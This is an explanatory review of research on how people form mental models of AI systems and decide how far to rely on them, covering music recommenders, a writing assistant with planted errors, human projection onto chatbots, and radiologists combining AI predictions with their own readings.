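Someone with four right answers at confidence 3 and two wrong answers at confidence 2 would score (4 × 3) − (2 × 2) = 8. Confident mistakes lower the score more than wrong guesses do, which suits a study of people who will act on their beliefs.

Participants who learned how AuPair worked had significantly sounder mental models of it, both straight after the lesson and five days later, so fifteen minutes was enough to teach ordinary listeners something lasting about a fairly complicated program. It is much less clear whether the lesson helped them correct AuPair. Musical taste has no right answers, so the researchers asked participants whether the result had been worth the effort of adjusting AuPair and how satisfied they were with its playlists. The soundness of participants' models predicted neither answer, and the two groups did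 not differ significantly in satisfaction.

The more participants' mental models improved in soundness over the five days, the more likely they were to find the effort worthwhile, although improvement explained only 7% of the variation in their answers. The link with satisfaction was weaker and just missed statistical significance (p = 0.053). Among participants who had learned how AuPair worked, those whose models improved more also made more adjustments (r = 0.39), but the other group showed no such relationship.

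Kulesza and colleagues take this as evidence that better understanding led to better corrections. They rejected the reverse explanation, that making corrections improved understanding, because the relationship was absent in the group without the extra lesson. But perhaps only people who know roughly how a program works can learn from its responses, in which case the same pattern would appear even if the corrections came first. The researchers assigned the lesson at random, but not how much each person's understanding improved, and the lesson had no clear effect on how well people thought the radio worked for them.

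The lesson may also have made people more confident in their ability to use unfamiliar software. That confidence rose over the study for 22 of the 30 people who received the lesson, compared with 16 of the 32 who didn't. The researchers tested the first figure against an even split rather than against the other group, so this evidence too is only suggestive. Greater confidence could matter for iteration, since people who fear making a system worse may not try to correct it.

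### How much to explain

Users have limited time, so designers also need to know which parts of a mechanism to explain. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes between an explanation's soundness, or how truthful each part of it is, and its completeness, or how much of the system it covers. The 2012 study used "soundness" to describe the listener's beliefs instead.

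They built another music recommender, which chose artists by finding listeners with tastes similar to the user's. It then chose songs with 100 decision trees, each a short series of tests on features such as tempo and loudness. A highly sound explanation showed some of the actual trees, but an unsound one wrongly attributed the choice to a single feature. A highly complete explanation included an overview of the whole process and all 15 similar listeners, while a less complete one left out the overview and showed as few as five listeners.

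Seventeen people listened to recommendations, read one of four combinations of these explanations on paper and said why they thought the program had chosen each song. Three of the four highest scores for understanding came from people whose explanations were both highly sound and highly complete. People who got the real trees without the overview scored among the lowest, because they had an accurate account of one component but little idea of where it fitted in. The researchers concluded that completeness mattered more than soundness, but warned against oversimplifying. People who received the complete but unsound explanations trusted them least, and one of them asked why the program kept returning to loudness.

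Each group had only four or five people, so these findings are tentative and need follow-up. The study measured how well participants understood the recommender but did not test whether that understanding helped them correct it. Every participant, even those given the best explanations, at some point thought the program used information it did not have, such as the singer's tone of voice, although all of them had a full list of what it used.

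How the detail is presented may also matter. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* found that people given all the detail at once did not consistently write better critiques than people given a summary. People who could open the detail step by step took in much more of it, without reporting much more mental effort than those given a summary.

### Explanations that persuade

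An explanation can also change what people do without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), a later study by several of the researchers who ran the Marvin experiments, found that explanations of individual AI recommendations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong.

This is awkward for anyone who expects explanations to improve oversight. A radiologist who sees why the software marked a spot should become more willing to accept correct marks and less willing to accept incorrect ones. If she becomes more willing to accept both, the explanation has persuaded her to trust the software more. Mueller and colleagues accept that explanations are partly meant to persuade, but only by helping people understand how the AI works and what mistakes it can make.

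People who think users need to know how a system works can fairly object that giving a reason for one recommendation doesn't explain the system. Some of these reasons help simply because they make an answer easier to check, whatever the user believes about the system. A fairer test would first teach people how the system works and then observe how they handle its errors.

### The cover-letter experiment

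Rismani and colleagues ran such a test with 48 people in Montréal. They chose people who had written cover letters before but knew little about AI writing assistants, so that existing beliefs would interfere less. Each participant watched one of two videos about CoAuthor, an assistant that suggests how to continue a text. The functional video lasted about four minutes and showed how to use CoAuthor. The structural video lasted about nine minutes. It contained the same material and also explained how CoAuthor generates its suggestions, with examples of how the user's text and instructions affect them.

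Participants then had up to 20 minutes to write a letter applying for a customer-service job. Whenever they pressed Tab, CoAuthor offered up to five continuations, which they could accept, edit or ignore. They could also type instructions into a separate box. The researchers made two of every five suggestions contain one spelling or grammar mistake, such as a verb that did not agree with its subject. They chose these mistakes because they are easy to recognise and fix, so a letter full of them would be a sign of poor oversight.

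The structural video taught people about how the system works. For example, 79% of those who saw it knew that CoAuthor filters the language model's suggestions before showing them, compared with 21% of the others. The researchers expected those who saw the video to steer the assistant more actively, accept fewer flawed suggestions and write cleaner letters.

| Measure | Functional video | Structural video | Result |
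|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted, as a share of requests | 65% | 69% | No significant difference |
| Share of accepted suggestions with a planted error | 15% | 23% | p = 0.084 |
| Flawed suggestions accepted per 100 words | 0.6 | 1.1 | p = 0.015 |
| Ease of use, out of 5 | 3.9 | 4.4 | p = 0.022, not significant after correction for multiple tests |

People who saw the structural video wrote letters with more errors per word, as counted by the grammar checker Grammarly. The difference was moderate (d = 0.67, about two-thirds of a standard deviation). They did not differ significantly from the others in how often they requested suggestions, how much they edited the ones they accepted, how many instructions they gave or how much of the letter they wrote themselves. The researchers' ratings of the letters for relevance, flow and tone did not differ either. The structural group's instructions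 were somewhat more descriptive, but only in a handful of cases.

Both groups still exercised some oversight. Since 40% of the suggestions contained a planted error, about 40% of the suggestions accepted by someone choosing at random would have been flawed. Even in the structural group, the share of accepted suggestions with errors was not much more than half that.

### Overtrust and other explanations

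Rismani and colleagues suggest, but do not establish, that the structural video caused overtrust. The detailed account of how CoAuthor worked may have made it seem more competent, so people relied on it more than they should have. The higher ratings for ease of use fit this idea, and one participant linked her confidence in handling the suggestions to the introduction she had received.

The researchers did not measure trust directly, and some of their evidence points the other way. In the interviews, all the participants reported noticing errors in the suggestions. Both groups mostly disagreed that the suggestions were error-free, with average ratings of 1.7 and 2.1 out of 5. People in the structural group can hardly have accepted flawed suggestions because they believed CoAuthor made no mistakes. They may have trusted themselves to catch errors later, or cared more about what a suggestion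 said than about its grammar. They may also have been tired after a longer video. More of them got an easy question wrong just after watching it, and the researchers think its length may have contributed.

Native language could account for part of the difference. Two-thirds of the functional group were native English speakers, compared with 42% of the structural group. When the researchers adjusted for language, the groups no longer differed significantly in flawed suggestions per word (p = 0.073) or in the share of accepted suggestions that were flawed (p = 0.132). But language had no significant effect in these analyses, so it doesn't clearly explain the gaps. The paper doesn't report this adjustment for errors in the finished letters, where it is most needed.

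It is also quite possible that the difference in accepted suggestions arose by chance. The analysis was exploratory, done to make sense of a surprising result, and the researchers did not correct it for the number of tests. A pilot study with eight people had found the opposite pattern, with errors in 22% of the suggestions accepted by the functional group and 11% of those accepted by the structural group. The researchers used that difference to choose the sample size for the main study, which then reversed it. The evidence for a difference in the finished letters is stronger. The paper describes its test as one-sided, even though the result went against the prediction, but a two-sided test on the same figures would still be significant, at about p = 0.025.

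The assistant used GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an old OpenAI model that completes sentences. The researchers controlled the number of errors, so the model's age matters little there, but it does affect how far the result applies today. Current assistants often write whole drafts, and their mistakes are more likely to be false statements in faultless prose, which people need different knowledge to catch, than verbs in the wrong form. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that explaining how an assistant works will by itself make people more careful. The evidence that it makes them less careful is weaker, and a larger study with balanced groups could easily overturn that finding.

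### Knowledge that bears on the error

Defenders of structural knowledge can fairly reply to this experiment that the video taught people nothing about the errors they had to catch. The researchers' list of what each video covered does not mention errors. Knowing that CoAuthor continues the last sentence in a likely way does not help anyone spot a misspelt word, and knowing that it filters suggestions might even have encouraged people to assume the program had already removed the bad ones. The relevant fact about the mechanism was that a second request to the language model rewrote two of every five suggestions to include a mistake, and the researchers could hardly reveal that without spoiling the test.

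The idea behind this reply predates the experiment by decades. Kieras and Bovair argued that knowledge of a mechanism is useless unless people can infer from it what to do. By that standard, the cover-letter experiment tested the wrong kind of knowledge. The AuPair lesson came much closer to the right kind because it told people which words would steer the radio.

But the reply also narrows the view. If knowing the mechanism helps only by telling people where errors will occur, it may be simpler to tell them about the errors directly, as Cabrera and colleagues did with their behaviour descriptions. Structural knowledge can offer more when one fact about the mechanism covers many cases that nobody has listed. If the radiologist is right that the software never sees earlier scans, she can infer that it cannot distinguish a scar that has been stable for ten years from a growth that appeared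 last month, and that it will make the same mistake with any other finding that only a comparison over time would settle. Being told that the software is a neural network trained on a large collection of X-rays would not let her make such predictions.

The useful facts in these examples are about what information the AI model receives and what the surrounding software does with its output. People can learn such facts in minutes and draw firm conclusions from them, much as they could from the phaser diagram. But these facts, like warnings about errors, can go out of date when a company updates its product.

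Facts about how the language model works internally are harder to use. Suppose the developer checks the search results and finds that the chatbot received only the current policy page, yet it still promises thirty days. She has ruled out the documents as the cause, but she can't tell which change to the prompt will work just from knowing that the model predicts likely text.

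## Third view: people judge AI systems as they judge other people

The developer can't say where the language model fails or how it turns a prompt into an answer, but she still has to try something, so she draws on what she knows about people. If a new shop assistant kept quoting the wrong return period, she might suspect he had missed the rule in a long handbook and copy it onto the first page. She treats the chatbot the same way when she moves the fourteen-day rule to the top of the prompt.

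People have good reasons to start from a model of a human. Everyone has years of practice in predicting other people. AI companies also invite the comparison by giving a product a name and displaying its answers as if someone were typing them. Dreyfuss and Raux (*Human Learning about AI*, 2025) call the habit human projection but decline to call it an error. Someone who learned what AI can do one task at a time would make fewer false assumptions, but might take so long that they missed much of the benefit of AI.

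### The ability model

Dreyfuss and Raux's ability model describes how people judge one another. In the model, a person of ability θ has a chance p(θ, δ) of succeeding at a task of difficulty δ, and this chance rises with ability and falls with difficulty. The model also assumes that success on a hard task is stronger evidence of high ability than success on an easy one, and that failure on an easy task is stronger evidence of low ability than failure on a hard one. The statistical models behind school tests have the same properties.

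Suppose a teacher thinks a new student is equally likely to be strong or weak, and knows how often each kind of student answers correctly:

| | Easy question | Hard question |
|---|---|---|
| Strong student | 98% | 60% |
| Weak student | 80% | 20% |

If the student gets an easy question wrong, the chance that he is strong drops from 50% to 9%, because weak students make such mistakes ten times as often as strong ones. A wrong answer to a hard question lowers the chance only to 33%. A right answer raises it to 55% if the question is easy and to 75% if it is hard. The teacher then uses her estimate of his ability to predict how he will do on other questions. At first she gives him a 40% chance of answering a hard question correctly, and one mistake on an easy question lowers that to 24%.

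This reasoning works for students but can mislead the teacher when she judges an AI system. Suppose good systems answer 90% of questions correctly and poor ones 60%, however hard people find the questions. Poor systems make four times as many errors as good ones, so an error on any question should lower the chance that the system is good from 50% to 20%. If the teacher applies what she knows about students, she instead lowers it to 9% after an error on an easy question and to 33% after one on a hard question. She also wrongly expects the system to do better on easy questions than on hard ones. She may therefore stop using it for hard questions that it would answer well, or stop checking its answers to easy questions because it has solved a hard one. Similarly, a radiologist who sees software miss an obvious fracture may give too little weight to its next mark on a faint nodule.

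People may project only in part. Dreyfuss and Raux write the difficulty that a person assumes a task has for an AI as

λ × (difficulty for humans) + (1 − λ) × (difficulty for the AI),

where λ runs from 0, for no projection, to 1, for full projection. They derive this from a person who starts with human difficulty as a best guess and adjusts it in the light of noisy evidence about the AI. If s² is the variance of the noise and h² is the variance of the initial guess, then λ = s²/(s² + h²). The less reliable someone's evidence about an AI, the more sense it makes to rely on what they know about people.

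### Predicting answers to school mathematics

To test the theory, Dreyfuss and Raux took 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. They gave each problem once to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5, and measured each problem's difficulty for humans by the share of adults recruited online who got it wrong. ChatGPT solved 82% of the problems, compared with 67% for people. Its errors were almost unrelated to human difficulty, and it failed about a fifth of the problems at every level.

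The researchers then paid 911 people to predict ChatGPT's results and 222 others to predict those of a randomly chosen person. Participants tried each problem themselves first. The first group expected ChatGPT to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest. Their average forecast of 80% was very close to ChatGPT's actual score, but they mispredicted which problems it would get wrong.

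Forecasts about people fell from 85% to 30% as difficulty rose, about twice as steeply as forecasts about ChatGPT. Participants may have projected only partly onto ChatGPT, or they may have projected fully but thought it better at mathematics than most people. The second explanation has some support, because among the most optimistic tenth of those who predicted human results, forecasts fell at nearly the same rate as the forecasts about ChatGPT.

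In the last part of the experiment, participants predicted ChatGPT's result on a hard problem, saw how it had done on another problem and revised their prediction. The ability model predicted the direction of every difference. The researchers estimated that a success on a hard problem raised the prediction by about 13 percentage points more than a success on an easy one, and that a failure on an easy problem lowered it by only about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one. These results therefore support the idea that silly mistakes ruin an AI's reputation less strongly than the idea that impressive feats improve it.

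Nobody had told the participants that ChatGPT's errors were unrelated to how hard people find a task, so their forecasts were reasonable guesses, though wrong. A stricter test is whether people still project human difficulty onto an AI system after they have seen many of its results.

### Sixty decisions about delegation

Dreyfuss and Raux argue that experience may not correct someone who projects fully. Suppose people are better at a firm's easy tasks and an AI is better at its hard ones. If the manager first tries the AI on hard tasks, she sees it do better than her staff, infers that it is more able than they are, and gives it the easy tasks too. If she first tries it on easy tasks, she sees it do worse, infers that it is less able, and keeps it away from the hard tasks too. Once she stops using it, she gets no more results that could change her mind. Dividing the tasks between staff and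 AI would be best, but someone who reasons this way never settles on it.

In their experiment, participants decided 60 times whether to delegate a problem to a person or an AI, and saw after each decision whether their choice had succeeded. People solved 78% of the blue problems but only 23% of the green ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. Finally, participants chose who would solve ten problems of each colour. Half of the participants dealt with "Morgan", an AI with a human-like logo whose answers appeared as if typed. The others dealt with a "black box", which the instructions described without any reference to human beings.

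Of the people who dealt with Morgan, 34% gave the AI both sets of problems, compared with 15% of those who dealt with the black box. The best choice was to give the AI only the green problems, which 55% of the Morgan group and 73% of the black box group did.

These figures come from a second sample of 117 people. In the first sample of 309, fewer people over-adopted the black box than Morgan, but those shown the black box were no more likely to make the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux think many participants had misjudged which colour was harder for people, so they labelled the problems "grade school" and "high school" in the second sample. Presenting the AI as a black box also lowered expectations of it from the start. This alone could have reduced over-adoption, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for those expectations.

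The results also show the limits of projection. More than half of the people who dealt with Morgan settled on a division of labour that a full projector would never settle on. Giving the AI everything was also a small mistake, averaging 13.2 right answers out of 20, compared with 14.4 for the best choice. People with more to lose might have paid closer attention to the results.

### Mistakes that no reasonable person would make

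Besides their sense of what is difficult, people might also project onto AI systems their sense of which misunderstandings are natural. A parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy might forgive an answer about where to install one. An answer about the best brand of baby food would be equally useless, but a person who gave it would seem hopelessly confused.

Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey matches each question to a collection of answers that people have checked, so when it fails, it gives a good answer to the wrong question. The researchers chose five pairs of conversations from about 2,200 real ones. In each pair, users had asked the same thing in different words and received equally useless answers, but parents had rated one misunderstanding as much more reasonable than the other.

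In the main experiment, 905 current or expecting parents saw the chatbot Dewey give three helpful answers and then two useless ones. Participants' estimate of Dewey's accuracy fell 80% more when the useless answers were unreasonable than when they were reasonable, and their trust fell 75% more. Of those who had seen unreasonable errors, 39% then asked for a link to the chatbot rather than to a list of articles, compared with 49% of the others. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second used Dewey. These percentages represent only about six and fifteen people, so the evidence about later use is much weaker than the evidence about beliefs.

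Parents rated most of Dewey's answers as highly useful, so the participants who turned away from it missed out on useful answers. But the experiment did not measure whether a system that makes bizarre mistakes is generally worse than one that makes natural ones. Because Dewey works by matching texts, its two kinds of error are roughly equally informative, but users of another chatbot could not assume the same.

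### How a more capable model can do worse

The mathematics experiment dealt with one subject. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) examined how people's beliefs about a model carry over from one subject to another. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such generalisations, with questions from 79 tasks in areas such as mathematics, law and logical reasoning.

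For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one did not change people's beliefs about the other. A right answer about a television comedy, for example, was unlikely to affect expectations about arithmetic. The researchers therefore trained a program to find pairs that would change beliefs and used more of those. According to their best program, a wrong answer had a 46% chance of changing a belief about another question, compared with 32% for a right answer. As the ability model predicts, a right answer to a basic question about colour was unlikely to change beliefs about a complex chemistry question, but a wrong one was more likely to.

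Vafa and colleagues use their results to argue that a better model can do worse in practice, because people choose which tasks to give it. Imagine two language models that answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. A user sees that the first model is good only for arithmetic and gives it 100 arithmetic questions, all of which it gets right. He assumes that the second can do any mathematics and gives it 100 questions of each of the three kinds. It gets 200 of the 300 right, or 67%.

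The second model has still given 100 more right answers. These make up for the 100 wrong ones unless a wrong answer harms the user more than a right one helps him. Human projection is therefore most dangerous where mistakes do serious harm, as in medicine.

The researchers found a similar pattern when they scored eight real language models by how well people's expectations matched each model's answers. GPT-4 scored best for users who would rely on a model whenever they were more than 50% confident in it, but worst for users who required 99% confidence.

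This second result is weak evidence that GPT-4 would have done more harm. At the 99% threshold, all eight scores lay between 0.379 and 0.392, and the researchers estimated people's expectations with a program rather than asking about each model. The score at that threshold depends almost entirely on how confident people are in a model's wrong answers. The number of wrong answers doesn't affect it, so making fewer mistakes did not improve GPT-4's score. The comparison suggests that people may be slightly too confident in the answers that a strong model still gets wrong.

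### More able and more uniform than a person

*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) found that people expect an AI's ability to vary less across topics than a person's, which suggests that they don't simply treat it as another person. In the study, 203 participants answered trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics, in sixteen sets of twelve. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of either another person or an AI. The researchers chose language models whose accuracy in each topic was close to that of the people.

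Participants who received no feedback expected the AI to beat them by an average of 3.0 points out of 12, and another person to beat them by 0.8. Feedback reduced this difference, but after sixteen sets, participants still rated the more accurate AI about 0.6 points above an equally accurate person.

Participants also expected the AI's abilities to rise and fall together. Those who thought it was good at art history tended to think it was good at video games too. This tendency was much stronger than when they judged a person, even though the real patterns were similar for both. Participants noticed some differences between topics but were slow to see how uneven the AI's abilities were. The idea of an AI as one general intelligence may come from fiction or marketing as much as from experience with people.

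Kelly and colleagues also found that participants used their own results to estimate other people's, but relied on them much less to estimate the AI's. When they thought they had done badly on a set, they lowered their estimate for another person but hardly changed it for the AI. They seem to apply the ability model to the AI while assuming that it is unusually able. Given these results, human projection cannot mean that people think the AI is like them in every way.

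### Expecting an AI to choose as one would oneself

The result is different for decisions with no right answer. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) asked 300 people in January 2025 to make nine economic choices, such as how much of 100 tokens to give to a stranger or to stake on a gamble. Participants then predicted what an AI chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, would choose on a user's behalf. They did not know which model it was.

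In all nine problems, people's average prediction of the AI's choice was much closer to the average human choice than to GPT-4o's. For example, people gave away 27 tokens on average and predicted that the AI would give 32, but it gave 49. On one gamble, they staked an average of 32 tokens and predicted that the AI would stake 36, but it staked 12.

Participants also expected the AI to choose as they had, which He and colleagues call self-projection. For each extra token a participant gave away, their prediction for the AI rose by about a third of a token. Generous participants also predicted a more generous AI in a problem they had not faced before, so they were not just repeating an earlier answer. In a later experiment, the researchers asked 300 other people to predict what human participants would choose. Self-projection onto the AI was, on average, 87% as strong as self-projection onto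 people. Participants with more experience of AI showed little sign of projecting less.

He and colleagues show mathematically how this leads people to delegate too much. Suppose someone's ideal choice differs from the average person's by θ, and an AI makes the choice that suits the average person. She loses θ² by delegating. If she projects a share ρ of the difference onto the AI, she expects to lose only (1 − ρ)²θ². When ρ is 0.4, a typical value in the experiment, she expects 36% of the real loss, so she may delegate a decision she should have made herself. People with very unusual tastes can end up better off than people with moderately unusual ones, because they still notice the mismatch and decide for themselves.

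People may think an AI knows more than they do but shares their preferences, which would explain the contrast with the trivia study. Neither study tested this directly. If people do think this way, they may leave out instructions that seem obvious to them. The developer may not tell her chatbot how to treat a customer who returns a gift one day late, because the decent response seems obvious to her. Another shop owner may leave out the same instruction because the opposite policy seems obvious to him.

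### Names, metaphors and companions

Developers and journalists can strengthen or weaken the comparison with people by how they present a system. They can use priming, exposing people to an idea before they use the system, or they can use metaphor. According to *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, one known influence on reliance is whether a description presents an algorithm as a novice or an expert.

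In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed three groups of people different videos about language models, each under five minutes long. The first video presented the models as machines and explained how they generate text. The second presented them as tools and explained which tasks they suit, and the third presented them as companions with their own intentions. A fourth group saw no video. The 470 participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities.

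The companion video raised average ratings of cognitive capacities, such as remembering things, from 4.5 in the other groups to 5.0, and of emotional capacities from 1.6 to 2.2. It had no effect on ratings of physical capacities, such as feeling tired. Nine months later, the researchers found the same pattern among 604 new participants. Yet people who saw the companion video did not trust language models' answers more than the other groups did. Trust was highest after the tool video, at 4.8, compared with 4.3 after the companion video.

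The second experiment also measured reliance. Participants answered hard factual questions with the help of Theta, an invented AI system that was wrong half the time. They agreed with Theta on about 75% of questions, and the video made no significant difference overall. The video mattered only when Theta contradicted itself, for example by saying that divers can visit a sunken city and then that the authorities have banned diving there. These contradictions reduced agreement from 85% to 62% across all groups, and from 87% to 57% among people who had seen the machine video.

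The delegation experiment with Morgan and the black box found a larger effect of presentation on behaviour. One possible reason is that its participants had to choose before seeing any answer, so they could rely only on their beliefs about the AI. Theta's users saw an answer and could check it for flaws, whatever they thought of its source. If this explanation is right, human-like presentation should affect people's decisions to delegate more than their decisions to accept a finished answer. No experiment has yet compared the two directly.

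### A test with diagrams

Human projection predicts that failures on easy tasks will put people off an AI more than failures on hard ones. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* tested this. Participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The rules made it sensible for participants to bid what they thought the chance was worth.

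Participants' bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones, a small difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.16). The estimate is imprecise, however, and the true effect could be as large as that of two extra errors.

Participants' beliefs changed more than their bids did. Errors on simple diagrams lowered their general expectations of how useful AI would be to them more than errors on complex diagrams did (p = 0.036). In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI also bid significantly less after five errors on simple diagrams than after five errors on complex ones. That fits the idea that people rely on a model of a human when they know little about AI.

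The researchers suggest that reliance depends on both whether an AI's pattern of errors matches what people expect and how clearly they can see that pattern. A calculator is unlike a person because it excels at arithmetic but cannot hold a conversation, yet people use it without hesitation because they know what it can do. The diagrams came in order of complexity, so participants could easily see where the tool failed. Unlike participants in the mathematics experiment, they did not have to infer its ability from a single mistake. Human projection may matter most early on, or when users can see no pattern in the errors.

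### Do current models' errors track human difficulty?

The third view holds that people expect an AI to make more errors on tasks that humans find harder, and that AI errors do not follow this pattern. The evidence for the first claim is much stronger than for the second. ChatGPT 3.5's results on school mathematics are outdated, and the other evidence that Dreyfuss and Raux cite for a continuing mismatch dates from 2023 and 2024. The strongest system in the comparison by Vafa and colleagues was GPT-4. The diagram experiment is recent, but its researchers planted the errors themselves. None of these experiments measured how closely a 2026 model's errors follow human difficulty.

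More recent work gives only indirect evidence on whether models make more errors on tasks that people find harder. The nested legal exceptions that models handled poorly in *Confidently Wrong* are probably hard for people too. Zhou and colleagues showed that errors depend on what a task demands, but those demands may not match what people find difficult, because a model may be weak in an ability that people take for granted.

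High accuracy doesn't show whether the ability model fits an AI system either. A system that is wrong on 1% of questions may make those errors mostly on hard questions or spread them evenly. The ability model is a good shortcut if the errors are mostly on hard questions, and users are then right to worry when they see an easy failure. But if the errors are spread evenly, users who check only the hard answers will miss the errors on easy questions.

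Self-projection depends less on the state of the technology. As He and colleagues point out, a model that gives everyone the same answer cannot match the preferences of people who want different things, however capable it becomes. Personal settings and memory can narrow the gap, but only for preferences the system can learn.

The developer can test whether the claim about errors holds for her own chatbot. She could ask colleagues to rate a few hundred test questions by how hard a new shop assistant would find them, then compare the ratings with the chatbot's mistakes. If the two are unrelated, she should check simple answers about opening hours as carefully as complicated ones about customs duty.

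## Fourth view: effort and errors of judgement decide reliance more than the mental model does

Suppose everything the radiologist believes about the software is true. She knows it is more accurate than most of her colleagues and is given only the X-ray. She still has to combine its prediction with her own reading and decide how much time to spend checking. On the fourth view, people go wrong at these two steps so often that a better mental model would not help them much. There was a hint of this in the hotel-review experiment, where participants learned which reviews the AI usually got wrong but still failed to override it correctly.

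### What AI predictions did for radiologists

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 227 professional radiologists, most of whom worked for companies that read images remotely for hospitals. The radiologists examined chest X-rays of past patients and estimated the probability of cloudy patches in the lungs and of abnormalities of the heart and central chest. They also said whether each finding called for treatment or follow-up.

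Each radiologist read some X-rays with no other information, some with an AI's predictions, some with the patient's clinical history and some with both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. A group of 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients' X-rays in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget their earlier answers.

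The AI, CheXpert, was trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays and gave a probability for each finding. The radiologists got a much better introduction to it than most AI users get. They read about how it worked and how it compared with radiologists, learned that it used only the X-ray, saw 50 examples of its output and had to pass a comprehension test. In a survey afterwards, only 16% thought it was inaccurate.

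Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy against the average judgement of five experienced chest specialists. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, but seeing the clinical history cut the average error in their probability estimates by 4%.

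Seeing the AI's predictions reduced the average gap between the radiologists' estimates and the AI's by 18%, so they had not ignored it. They did better when the AI was confident that a finding was absent and worse when its prediction fell in the middle of the range, and these effects cancelled out. Extra information should not make people do worse on average if they use it correctly, so the radiologists must have been using it incorrectly.

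### Two opinions about the same image

Agarwal and colleagues infer two errors. To estimate them, they describe how a radiologist reaches a final judgement with an equation, shown here in simplified form:

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(odds from her own reading)

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its prediction is if the finding is present than if it is absent. A radiologist who combined the evidence perfectly would have b = 1 and d = 1. The estimates were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the correct weight. The researchers call this automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias.

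The other error was to treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same image. Two opinions that share a source deserve less combined weight than two independent ones. Take 100 patients with a nodule and 100 without. The radiologist suspects a nodule in 80 of the first group and 20 of the second, and the software marks one equally often. Her suspicion alone therefore means an 80% chance of a nodule. What their agreement adds depends on how often they are right and wrong about the same patients:

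| | Both suspect a nodule, and there is one | Both suspect a nodule, and there is none | Chance of a nodule when both suspect one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent opinions | 64 | 4 | 94% |
| Overlapping opinions | 70 | 10 | 88% |

If the two opinions are independent, both are wrong about only 4 of the healthy patients, and agreement raises the chance that they are right from 80% to 94%. If the same rib crossings mislead both, they might be wrong together about 10, and agreement raises the chance only to 88%. A radiologist who assumes independence in that second case will be too confident.

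In this example, giving the software too little weight would partly correct the overconfidence. In other cases, ignoring the overlap moves the radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose one patient in ten has a cloudy patch, the radiologist puts this patient's chance at 60%, and the AI puts it at 30%. Because 30% is well above the 10% average, the prediction on its own is evidence of a patch. If she treats it as independent evidence, a correct calculation raises her estimate from 60% to 85%. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, it rises to 67%. But software examining the same suspicious shadow would usually give a high figure too, so 30% may be low for a patient like this. If so, she should have lowered her estimate below 60%.

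The radiologists' estimates followed this pattern. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, they gave higher probabilities on average with the AI than without it, whereas the correct calculation would have lowered them. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that ignoring the overlap would move the radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction in 22.5% of assessments, and in those cases seeing the AI's prediction made radiologists less accurate. They also show mathematically that underweighting alone could not have caused this, because someone who moves too little, but always in the right direction, still benefits from the AI.

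The evidence for these two errors is less direct than the evidence that average performance did not improve. The researchers registered the main comparisons in advance, but not the procedure for estimating and choosing between models of how radiologists update their beliefs. Still, the chosen model fit the radiologists' answers considerably better than the alternatives, including one in which they reported the higher of their own probability and the AI's.

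### Giving each case to the radiologist or the AI

Because the radiologists combined the evidence badly, Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a hospital should give most cases to either the AI alone or a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction. When the AI is confident that a finding is absent, it does better alone than a radiologist does with its help. When it is uncertain, the radiologist does better without seeing its prediction. Radiologists also took about 4% longer with the AI's help.

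The best way to divide cases between radiologists and the AI depends on the cost of a missed diagnosis. For cloudy patches in the lungs, the researchers calculated that the AI should decide almost every case if a miss costs society less than $100. If a miss costs far more, radiologists should take part in about half the cases, mostly without the AI. This advice holds only as long as radiologists make errors in combining the evidence. If they combined it correctly, many more cases would go to radiologists with AI assistance.

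CheXpert dates from 2019, and more accurate software would strengthen the case for letting the AI decide alone. Radiologists using it would still have to learn to allow for the overlap, though. The recommendation also rests on averages, and 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI. Agarwal and colleagues say the recommendation may not carry over to generative AI, where people do more than combine two probabilities.

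### When checking is worth the effort

People can combine an AI's answer with other evidence only if they look at that evidence, and many don't. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that accepting an answer unchecked is a strategic choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain. Other researchers often attribute it to mental shortcuts. The developer checks her chatbot's answer about returns because it takes seconds. Checking an answer about customs duty might take half an hour of reading, so she may accept it even if she thinks the chatbot is less reliable on that subject.

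Suppose an AI is wrong 20% of the time, and checking its answer always reveals the right one. If a right answer earns 50 cents, checking gains a person 0.2 × 50 = 10 cents on average, which may be worth the effort. If a right answer earns 1 cent, checking gains a fifth of a cent, and few people would bother. Two people with the same accurate mental model can therefore rely on an AI to very different degrees because they stand to gain different amounts from checking.

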